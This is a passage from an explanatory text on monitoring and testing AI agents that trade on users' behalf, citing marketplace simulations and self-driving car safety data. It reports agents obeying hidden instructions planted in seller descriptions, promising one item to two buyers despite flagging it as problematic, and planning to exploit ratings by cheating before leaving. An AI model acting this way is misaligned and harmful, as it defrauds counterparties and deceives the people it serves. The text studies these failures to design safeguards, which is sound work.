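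A purchase is worth twice the average price of its items to the customer if it includes everything they asked for, and nothing otherwise. Suppose a meal costs $12 on average. A customer who gets everything they asked for and pays $10 gains $14, because the meal is worth $24 to them. If they required outdoor seating and the restaurant has none, they lose the $10 they paid.

When the search tool supplied the three best matches, the strongest models came close to the best possible result. But the agents hardly compared offers. They accepted the first proposal in 60 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the model, and rarely chose the third. This doesn't hurt the customer if all the offers are equally good, but otherwise a fast seller can win the sale over a cheaper one. A monitor could block payment until the agent has received, say, three proposals, although the customer would wait longer.

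Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, a post about the same experiments, reports that customers gained less with every model when the number of search results rose from 3 to 100. With Claude Sonnet 4, their total gain fell from about $1,800 to $600, partly because the agent contacted businesses that didn't sell what the customer wanted. With GPT-4.1, it fell only from $1,850 to $1,700. A monitor that limits which strangers an agent may contact could therefore improve the agent's purchases as well as reduce the risk.

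Bansal and colleagues also let some businesses put manipulative text in their descriptions, such as fake awards, invented reviews, warnings of food poisoning at competitors, and hidden instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. Hidden instructions often led GPT-4o and two small open models to send every payment to the manipulator. The two small models also paid manipulators more when the text contained only fake awards or reviews. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may be harder to fool.

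### One phone and two buyers

The governed agent can also harm strangers. In *BazaarBench*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied this in simulated markets for second-hand goods, where agents buy and sell for their users. They first ran three markets for 30 simulated days, each with 100 agents all using the same model. They then ran copies of each market for another seven days. In each copy, a model under test controlled 20 of the agents, while the other 80 kept the original model.

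The tested agents received one of three sets of instructions. The ordinary instructions were to list only items they owned and to describe the items' condition truthfully. The second set added targets for sales and purchases, with deadlines. The third set was to get money out of other agents, for example by selling things they didn't have. Testing five models in three markets with each set of instructions took 45 runs.

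All five models tried to promise the same item to more than one buyer, even under ordinary instructions. The deadlines raised the number of these attempts from 71 to 107, although the agents were not instructed to break the rules.

Suppose an agent has one phone to sell and its user will accept no less than $180. The agent agrees to sell the phone to one buyer for $200, then accepts a second buyer's offer of $210. One of the buyers won't get a phone. A monitor that reads only one of the negotiations will miss this, because in each one the agent has a phone to sell, describes it truthfully and gets more than the minimum price.

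To catch this, the monitor needs a record that covers all the agent's deals. For each kind of item, it can apply the rule

$$\text{sold}+\text{promised}\ \le\ \text{owned}$$

where "owned" counts every unit the agent has had to sell. After the first deal, one phone is promised and one is owned. Accepting the $210 offer would make two promised, so the monitor blocks it. Its fallback could be to tell the second buyer that the phone is reserved and that the agent will write again if the sale falls through. This costs the user $10 at most. If the first buyer cancels, the number promised returns to zero and the agent can accept the second offer.

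A buyer's monitor needs the same kind of record for money. If a travel assistant with a $2,000 budget sends binding offers of $1,850 to two travel companies, each offer is within the budget, but together they commit the traveller to $3,700.

The record has to track the item rather than the listing. One seller in BazaarBench sold a charger, listed the same charger again, agreed to sell it to three more buyers, and then made counteroffers to another three.

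Showing a seller the deals it has accepted is not enough to stop it from promising an item twice either. Sellers could see these deals, although no field marked an item as promised. In the runs with ordinary instructions, there were 207 times when a seller saw two or more accepted deals for the same advertisement. In 34 of those cases, the seller went on to accept or counter another offer. A GPT-5.5 seller with a single tablet promised it to one buyer for $27 and then offered it to a second as a backup. The second buyer accepted. In its recorded reasoning, the seller called this a potential double sale and "problematic", but it confirmed both deals. A monitor should therefore enforce the rule instead of only reminding the agent of it.

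### When the user wants to cheat

The table shows the share of agreed deals that tested sellers completed for an item that was unavailable or in worse condition than they had stated.

| Tested model | Ordinary instructions | Told to exploit others |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.1% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.9% | 55.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.2% | 16.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 17.5% | 31.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19.7% | 41.4% |
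| All five | 15.4% | 33.4% |

The models differed far more when told to cheat than when told to behave, so a test using only ordinary instructions would not have shown that GPT-5.4 was the most willing to cheat. In the left column, about one deal in seven went wrong even though the sellers were told to be honest, which is a reason to be careful even with strangers who mean no harm.

Average weekly earnings per tested agent rose from $20 under ordinary instructions to $33 under the instructions to exploit others. Most of the increase came from agents selling things they had never had. A monitor that measured only its own user's gains would count this as an improvement. It therefore has to count harm to the other party as a failure too, much as RSS requires a car not to cause accidents as well as to avoid them. But a user who tells an agent to cheat is unlikely to install a monitor that prevents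 it, so the check has to come from somebody else, such as the marketplace, the payment company or the agent's developer.

Wang and colleagues also calculated what the agents would have earned if every buyer who inspected an item had discovered the problem and refused to buy. Weekly earnings would have been $17.65 under ordinary instructions and $18.18 under instructions to exploit others, so cheating would have gained the agents almost nothing. In the actual simulation, an inspection returned a quality value stored with the advertisement, so it usually agreed with the seller's claim. In the runs with instructions to exploit others, inspections showed a lower quality than advertised in 38 deals, and buyers cancelled 31 of them, which suggests that agents use accurate information when they get it.

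Each combination of market, model and instructions ran only once, with 20 tested agents, so small differences between models may be due to chance. The large rise for GPT-5.4 is much harder to explain by chance.

### Reputation and how sellers exploit it

An assistant that has never dealt with a seller can look at other people's experiences with it. Reputation systems collect ratings from past customers and show them to new ones. These systems work if a seller expects to lose more from a bad rating than it gains by cheating.

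Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, tested this in a simulated market where GPT-4o controlled all the buyers and sellers. Each seller secretly chose to make high-quality or low-quality goods and then advertised them as one or the other. The platform fixed the prices, so a seller earned $4 on an honest high-quality sale, $1 on an honest low-quality sale, and $6 by selling low-quality goods as high-quality. A deceived buyer lost $4 and could leave a negative rating, which other buyers saw only after a delay.

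Before the sellers acted, the researchers asked them about their plans and looked for five known ways to exploit ratings. Nobody had told the sellers to cheat, but all of them planned to cheat near the end of the market, when a bad rating would no longer matter. About 63 percent planned to return under a new identity, and 43 percent planned to cheat at the start, before any ratings appeared. The sellers also went on to make deceptive sales, an average of about 46 out of 357 per run. Lei and colleagues point to similar behaviour by people on eBay, where an earlier study found that negative feedback rises by 44 percent before a seller leaves.

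A good rating can therefore be most misleading just before the seller cheats, much as the Segway rider misled the car's monitor by standing still before setting off.

Ratings can also be fake from the start. In a Sybil attack, one agent registers under several identities, say A, B, C and D. The first three report good experiences with D, and the agent then trades as D. A monitor that counts recommendations would count three satisfied customers who don't exist. Reid and colleagues mention Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents, which would be an average of nearly 90 agents each. Owning many agents isn't an attack in itself, but a rating system that treated each one as an independent source would be easy to manipulate.

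### Bad deals without any cheating

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which agents traded real belongings. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees each received a budget of $100. Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to sell and buy, and their agents then negotiated on Slack for a week without consulting them. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met to exchange the goods. Most were satisfied, and 46 percent said they would pay for such a service.

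The company also ran three other copies of the market in which nothing changed hands. In two of the four markets, each employee had an even chance of getting an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, which are large differences when the average price was about $20. An Opus agent sold one broken folding bike for $65, and a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

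The employees didn't notice. On a fairness scale from 1 to 7, with 4 as even, they rated deals made by Opus 4.05 on average and deals made by Haiku 4.06. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference to prices once the researchers accounted for the higher prices those users had asked for.

A monitor that looks for lies, leaks and overspending would approve all of these deals. Comparing prices, which can expose an implausible hotel offer, would help here too, but it is harder to do for a used bike with a broken latch.

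Project Deal is weak evidence that agents can safely trade with strangers. The people behind the agents were colleagues who would have to meet in person, and Anthropic did not try to make the market adversarial.

### Limiting what a stranger can cost

A spending limit works whatever the stranger intends. It has to cover all deals together, because an agent that may spend $100 per deal can still lose $3,000 to 30 strangers. Reid and colleagues also recommend separate rules for how much an agent may risk with unknown partners, and hard limits on how many actions it can take in a given time, similar to the circuit breakers that halt trading on a stock exchange. They acknowledge that the thresholds are difficult to choose.

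None of these market studies compared different spending limits, so the case for limits relies on arithmetic. A limit also protects only the person whose money it covers, so it wouldn't stop an agent from promising the same phone twice.

### Escrow

In escrow, a third party holds money until both sides have done what they agreed to do. Lei and colleagues tested a version in which the seller can put down a deposit to guarantee that an advertisement is true. The deposit is $8 for goods advertised as high quality. A buyer who receives low-quality goods can pay $1 to challenge the seller, and receives the deposit if the challenge succeeds.

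A seller who cheats and loses a challenge ends up with 6 − 8 = −$2. Winning the challenge turns the buyer's $4 loss into a $3 gain, so the buyer has a reason to make it. If buyers challenge a share *q* of deceptive sales, a cheating seller earns 6 − 8*q* dollars on average. This is less than the $4 from an honest high-quality sale once *q* is above one quarter, so not every buyer has to challenge.

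Deceptive sales fell from an average of 45.8 to 14.0 per run, and from about 13 to 3 percent of all sales, although total sales rose. Honest trade also became more profitable. Sellers' total profit rose by about a third, and buyers' gains nearly doubled. The deposit also works at the end of the market, when a bad rating no longer deters deception.

The researchers then put sellers under financial pressure by sending them messages about higher fees, debts or a price war. Deposits nearly eliminated deceptive sales when the messages were about fees or debts. In the price war, sellers made 8.0 deceptive sales per run with deposits and 9.8 without, a difference well within the variation between runs. Lei and colleagues conclude that deposits protect buyers least when competition reduces profits. But the platform fixed all prices, so the price war existed only in the messages and did not reduce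 what sellers earned from an honest sale. The result may reflect how GPT-4o responds to a story of hardship more than how deposits work in a real price war. Each condition also had only five runs.

Escrow needs somebody who can tell whether the goods are as promised. This is simple in a simulation that records true quality. For less clear-cut work, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of the security of agents that handle money, describe a system called the Agent Commerce Protocol:

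1. The two agents agree on terms and sign them.
2. The protocol holds the payment and the finished work.
3. A third agent, the evaluator, judges whether the work meets the terms.
4. The protocol pays the seller or returns the money to the buyer.

An attacker who gains control of the evaluator could have it approve worthless work, so the buyer's monitor depends on another agent it doesn't control. Trading without escrow or verification may still be worse. Mao and colleagues cite an unaudited figure of more than $3 million in such deals between agents on one platform.

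### Verified identity

A verified identity ties an agent to the person or company responsible for it. In the Sybil example, the rating system could link A, B, C and D to the same owner and ignore the three recommendations. A seller with a bad record could no longer return under a new name, as 63 percent of the sellers in Lei and colleagues' market planned to. None of these studies measured how much identity checks reduce cheating, so they are mainly evidence that the problem exists.

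Some payment systems already identify agents. Reid and colleagues report that Mastercard's Agent Pay, launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant and both sides' banks see that an agent, not the cardholder, made a purchase. This helps the merchant more than the traveller, since it doesn't show the traveller's assistant whether the merchant is honest. A seller whose identity has been verified can still cheat, but the buyer then knows whom to complain about or sue.

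### Human approval

Bansal and colleagues recommend keeping people in control of critical actions, especially when the stakes are high. Anthropic says that Project Deal, where nobody approved anything, does not reflect how agents should operate in the real world. One employee's agent bought a snowboard identical to one the employee already owned, which the employee would have noticed at a glance. Approving deals would also have taken little work, since each of the 186 deals had two sides and the average participant would have approved between five and six in a week.

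The fairness ratings suggest that user approval wouldn't catch bad prices, because people who couldn't tell afterwards that a weaker agent had cost them money would probably have approved the same prices beforehand. Similarly, a user who is asked only whether to sell a phone for $210 will say yes, even if the agent has already promised the phone to somebody else. The approval request has to include that promise, which again requires a record across deals.

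A monitor can block some irreversible steps without involving a person. In BazaarBench's runs with ordinary instructions, tested agents tried in 188 deals to confirm the exchange before an inspection or the scheduled delivery. A simple rule about dates and inspections can block this, which leaves the user to decide the cases that need judgement. The traveller's assistant could compare quotes and hold a refundable room with an unknown hotel by itself, but ask the user before it pays for anything non-refundable or sends a passport number.

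## Testing a monitor when the other agents cannot be tested

The developer of the travel assistant's monitor will want to test it before a traveller relies on it. The developer can run the assistant thousands of times but has to use a stand-in for the hotel's agent, which belongs to somebody else. The stand-in may be more honest, more predictable or less skilled than the agents the assistant later meets. Passing the test therefore shows only that the monitor works with the stand-in, much as a conformal certificate covers only opponents like those in its sample.

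Developers of self-driving cars faced this problem first. They can at least test a car among real drivers and count the crashes, but Mobileye argued in 2017 that no company could drive far enough for the count to prove much.

### Thirty billion miles

Suppose a car has an accident with probability *p* in each hour of driving, and a test lasts 1/*p* hours, long enough to expect one accident. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that for any *p* below 0.1, the chance of seeing none is

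$$(1-p)^{1/p}\ \ge\ e^{-2}\approx 0.135$$

A car that crashes once in 1,000 hours on average has at least a 13 percent chance of finishing a 1,000-hour test without a crash, which is the same result as a car that never crashes would get. When crashes are rare, the true chance is close to 37 percent.

At an average of 30 miles per hour, a target of at most one fatality per billion hours means at most one per 30 billion miles. To be 95 percent sure of meeting that target, the developer would have to drive the car about 90 billion miles without a fatality.

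Changing one line of the planning software would restart the count, because nobody could know whether the change had introduced a new kind of failure. The miles also have to be difficult, since a car can collect any number of them on empty roads. Some companies instead count how often a safety driver has to take over, which happens far more often than an accident. But Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues doubt that such near misses predict accidents in the rare, hard cases.

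A simulator can supply billions of miles cheaply, but it has to simulate the other drivers too. Suppose a developer checks that the simulator and the road give the same accident rate for the car's present driving policy, then changes the policy. With a probability of one in 100 million, the new policy makes an odd move that confuses human drivers and leads to an accident. The old policy never made that move, so nobody has checked how the simulated drivers respond to it, and the simulator can miss the accident even though it was accurate about the old policy. Adding a monitor changes the driving policy in this way, because the car now brakes at moments when it previously would not have.

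The RSS proof avoids the need for this mileage, but we can learn how often real drivers exceed the limits it assumes only by observing them.

### The record on the road

Waymo had driven 271.3 million driverless miles by June 2026, which is less than 1 percent of 30 billion miles. Even at five million miles a week, the rest would take more than a century. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so the distance driven is already enough to be informative about injuries.

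Waymo compares its number of crashes with the number that average human drivers would have over the same distance in the same parts of the same cities. The human figures come from police records, adjusted upward because people don't report roughly one-third of injury crashes. The table shows all crashes in which anyone was hurt, whoever caused them. The intervals are calculated from the counts and don't include any error in the human estimate.

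| Injury crashes | Human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |
| Involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |

The reduction was 95 percent for crashes with a serious injury or a death. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), an earlier peer-reviewed study, covered 56.7 million miles and found 96 percent fewer injury crashes at intersections, with an interval of 87 to 99 percent.

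*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American body funded by insurers, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. The researchers read self-driving companies' accounts of 977 incidents and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They needed this test because the companies had to report even the slightest contact, while human drivers often report nothing, so the raw counts are not comparable. Over about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024, Waymo had 64 crashes that met or might have met this standard. Its crash rate was 68 percent lower than that of human drivers, with an interval of 60 to 75 percent. Estimates for rarer types of crash are much less precise. Only three of the 64 crashes involved a cyclist, so Waymo's true rate for such crashes could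 be anywhere from 62 percent below the human rate to almost four times as high.

Both comparisons use the average human driver, and that average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Nearly half of the Waymo vehicles in Teoh and colleagues' 64 crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. Mobileye's argument is about deaths, and Waymo says it still has too few miles for a significant result on those. At the human rate in Teoh and colleagues' data, drivers would be in about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles, so two or three more or fewer would change the comparison considerably.

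### Who began the crashes

Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of those expected from human drivers. In most of them, somebody else ran into the Waymo. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91 percent less often than human drivers did. Other drivers hit Waymo's cars from behind about 40 percent less often, but the uncertainty interval for that figure includes no difference. The researchers judged that the Waymo was not the main contributor in 54 of the 64 crashes, that it was in five, and that it may have been in the other five.

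A more recent review covers 78 driverless crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) sorts them as follows:

| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind | 48 |
| Another vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from another direction | 12 |
| Another road user hit a moving Waymo | 12 |
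| Nothing hit the Waymo | 2 |
| Responsibility was mixed or unclear | 4 |

In 72 of the 78 crashes, another road user ran into the Waymo. The Waymo was still partly to blame in a few of these, because it had stopped where stopping was forbidden or had braked for no clear reason. In one case, it braked for an emergency vehicle that may not have been there.

In the most dramatic case, nothing touched the Waymo. A routing error sent the car onto a freeway it was not cleared to use, near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right-hand lane, just past an entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. Four vehicles got around it. After more than two minutes, a fifth swerved out and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Stopping is a monitor's usual fallback, and here it protected the car but endangered people nearby. Understanding AI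 concludes that when Waymo's cars made mistakes, they were almost always too cautious.

The review relies on Waymo's own reports to the regulator. Waymo publishes no figures on fault, which it regards as a legal question. Passengers can also cause crashes. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault*, an earlier review of 45 crashes, includes three in which a passenger opened a door into somebody's path.

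All of this is strong evidence about the service as a whole but much weaker evidence about any monitor inside it. The crash rate also depends on the sensors, the planner, the choice of streets and the remote staff who advise the cars, so a car with an excellent planner and a useless monitor could have the same record. None of the published figures shows how often a safety check overruled the planner or whether the fallback then worked.

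The record also combines many versions of the software, because splitting it up would leave too few miles for each. It therefore can't certify the next version. Waymo instead assesses each release separately beforehand, and says the crash data do not establish what is "safe enough". Still, Mobileye's demand to start again after every change now looks too strict. Teoh and colleagues note that their 68 percent reduction is in line with the 64 and 55 percent found in studies of earlier versions. If software changes often made the cars dangerous, we would probably have seen it in the crash rate by now.

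Road data also have an advantage over any simulator because the other drivers are real and react to the real car. However, the data come from a few cities with little snow, at a time when humans drive most of the traffic.

### Searching for the likeliest crash

Instead of waiting for a rare crash, a tester can look for one. Adaptive stress testing uses a program that controls the other agents in a simulation and learns to make the tested system fail in the most probable way. Engineers have used it on aircraft collision avoidance as well as on cars. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, applied it to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing:

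1. At each time step, the program chooses how the pedestrian accelerates and how large the errors in the car's sensors are.
2. It pays a penalty for each choice, which grows with how unusual the choice is.
3. If the car and the pedestrian collide, the run ends with no further penalty.
4. If time runs out first, the program pays 10,000 points plus 1,000 for every metre between them.

Over many runs, the program learns the choices with the lowest total penalty. Suppose a collision is possible if the pedestrian suddenly sprints, at a penalty of 5, or if the pedestrian walks slightly fast for two steps while the sensors are slightly wrong, at a penalty of 3. The program will learn the second, which is more likely on a real street.

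Corso and colleagues then drew 1,000 sequences of choices from the trained program and used the RSS rules to judge the car's conduct in those that ended in a collision. The car had behaved properly in most of these collisions. In one, it slowed down as the pedestrian approached, and the pedestrian walked into its side. In a second set-up with two cars and two pedestrians, the program kept finding the same event, in which a pedestrian came too close to the leading car after it had stopped well short of the crossing. An engineer learns little from such events, because better braking would not have prevented them.

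The first of two changes counts a collision only if the car broke the RSS rules for more than a set share of the run. With this change, the car was at fault for more than a quarter of the time in most of the collisions found. In one, sensor errors kept the car from stopping for a pedestrian who had walked out in front of it. The second change rewards the program for finding collisions unlike those it has already found.

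The drawback of filtering by blame is that a stationary car breaks none of the RSS rules that Corso and colleagues used. The filter would therefore discard a crash like the one near the Golden Gate Bridge, along with most of the overcautious stops that Understanding AI describes. A developer would do better to keep two lists, one of collisions the car caused and one of collisions it only made more likely.

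The method also depends on which actions the designer allows the other agents to take and how likely the designer assumes each one is. For example, a pedestrian in this simulation can't throw something at the car. Any crash the search finds is a definite result about the simulated car, but the search may find none because it was too short or the list of actions was incomplete.

### Two gaps for LLM agents

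Stress testing works for cars because a simulator can represent a pedestrian reasonably well with a position and a speed. A travel company's agent is harder to simulate because it is private software that its owner can change overnight. Reid and colleagues describe two gaps that arise when agents from several organisations interact.

They call the first the joint evaluation gap. No organisation can test the combined system alone, because it can't inspect the other side's agent or run a copy of it. Suppose the traveller's monitor holds any large payment until the traveller confirms it, and the hotel's agent withdraws any quote after one minute. Both pass their owners' tests, but together they lose the room whenever the traveller takes longer than a minute to reply, which neither owner could have found out alone.

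The second is the population-scale monitoring gap. An organisation may see everything its own agents do and still miss a pattern that spreads across many organisations. Suppose ten hotels use pricing agents that each raise their price whenever a competitor does. Every hotel's monitor records a price within its limits, and the traveller's monitor receives one ordinary quote. Only somebody with the prices from all ten hotels could notice that they rise together.

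### Simulated counterparties

A developer working alone can narrow the first gap by building a range of plausible counterparties and testing against them. Reid and colleagues suggest including copies of the developer's own agent, but warn that the results depend heavily on what the developer assumes about the real counterparties.

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 contest that shows how hard it is to prepare an agent for unfamiliar partners. Entrants could practise in public scenarios, such as haggling or organising workers, before the organisers tested their agents in new scenarios with partners they had not met. In some scenarios, most participants were copies of the tested agent. In others, the tested agent was in a minority among agents with a different strategy,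 such as stubborn ones or ones that cooperated only if others did.

Some agents negotiated moderately well, but they did much worse when they had to persuade others or enforce a norm. Smith and colleagues conclude that the agents were far from cooperating reliably with new partners. The contest measured cooperation rather than safety, and the new partners were themselves simulations. Still, the results suggest that a developer should not test a monitor only against copies of its own agent, because copies are likely to share its habits and blind spots.

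### Joint tests

Reid and colleagues think organisations would learn more by bringing their real agents into a shared test environment, and recommend making this compulsory for members of a common scheme. The most ambitious plan is *Scaling Trust*, a programme of nearly £50 million run by ARIA, a British government research agency. It is building an arena where agents from competing teams will run small businesses that trade, make payments and sell real products. Other teams will earn rewards for finding weaknesses in them. This plan comes closest to closing the joint evaluation gap, but it has been delayed. ARIA first planned to launch the arena in the third quarter of 2026 and now expects to open it in early 2027.

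In the joint tests held so far, governments have worked together to test agents, but they have not tested how different companies' agents interact. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) reports that government institutes from several countries, led by the United Kingdom, Singapore and Japan, tested agents for data leaks, fraud and cybersecurity in 2025. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the aim as common best practice for testing agents, which should make results easier to compare.

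Britain's financial regulator announced a second group of firms for its AI Live Testing scheme, in which its specialists help a firm check an AI system (FCA, 2026). The FCA looks at the whole firm rather than only the model, but each test still covers only one firm.

A counterparty that gains by cheating can behave well even in a good joint test and cheat afterwards. Testing can prove that an agent is able to do something harmful, but no number of clean runs can prove that it isn't. Test results also go out of date. Reid and colleagues imagine a booking agent that passes its tests in a market with a handful of similar agents. Six months later, it competes with dozens of them for the same few places, and they have adapted their strategies. Reid and colleagues advise developers to update the simulated market regularly and to compare the agent's behaviour with its own past behaviour, which shows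 drift even when the market has changed.

### Shared incident reports

For the second gap, Reid and colleagues recommend that participants report incidents to one another and that shared infrastructure combine their data to look for patterns. A marketplace that sits between the agents could do this for its own members. On the open internet, no operator is in that position, and the infrastructure doesn't exist. Reid and colleagues write that, in practice, organisations discover incidents internally and do not share them.

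Compulsory reporting can provide useful evidence, as it has for self-driving cars. Since 2021, the American road safety regulator has required companies to report crashes, and both Teoh and colleagues and Understanding AI based their reviews on those reports. But the reports can be repetitive or incomplete. Teoh and colleagues had to reduce 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents, because companies filed updates and sometimes more than one reported the same crash. Some accounts were entirely redacted, and Tesla removes nearly all the important details from its reports, according to Understanding AI.

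Most importantly, the regulator does not require companies to report how far their cars drive. Teoh and colleagues could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, which publishes its mileage voluntarily. A reporting scheme for LLM agents would have the same weakness if it counted failed bookings and leaked passports but not the total number of transactions. It would also need a common reference number for each transaction, so that the traveller's and the hotel's reports of the same failure weren't counted as two failures.
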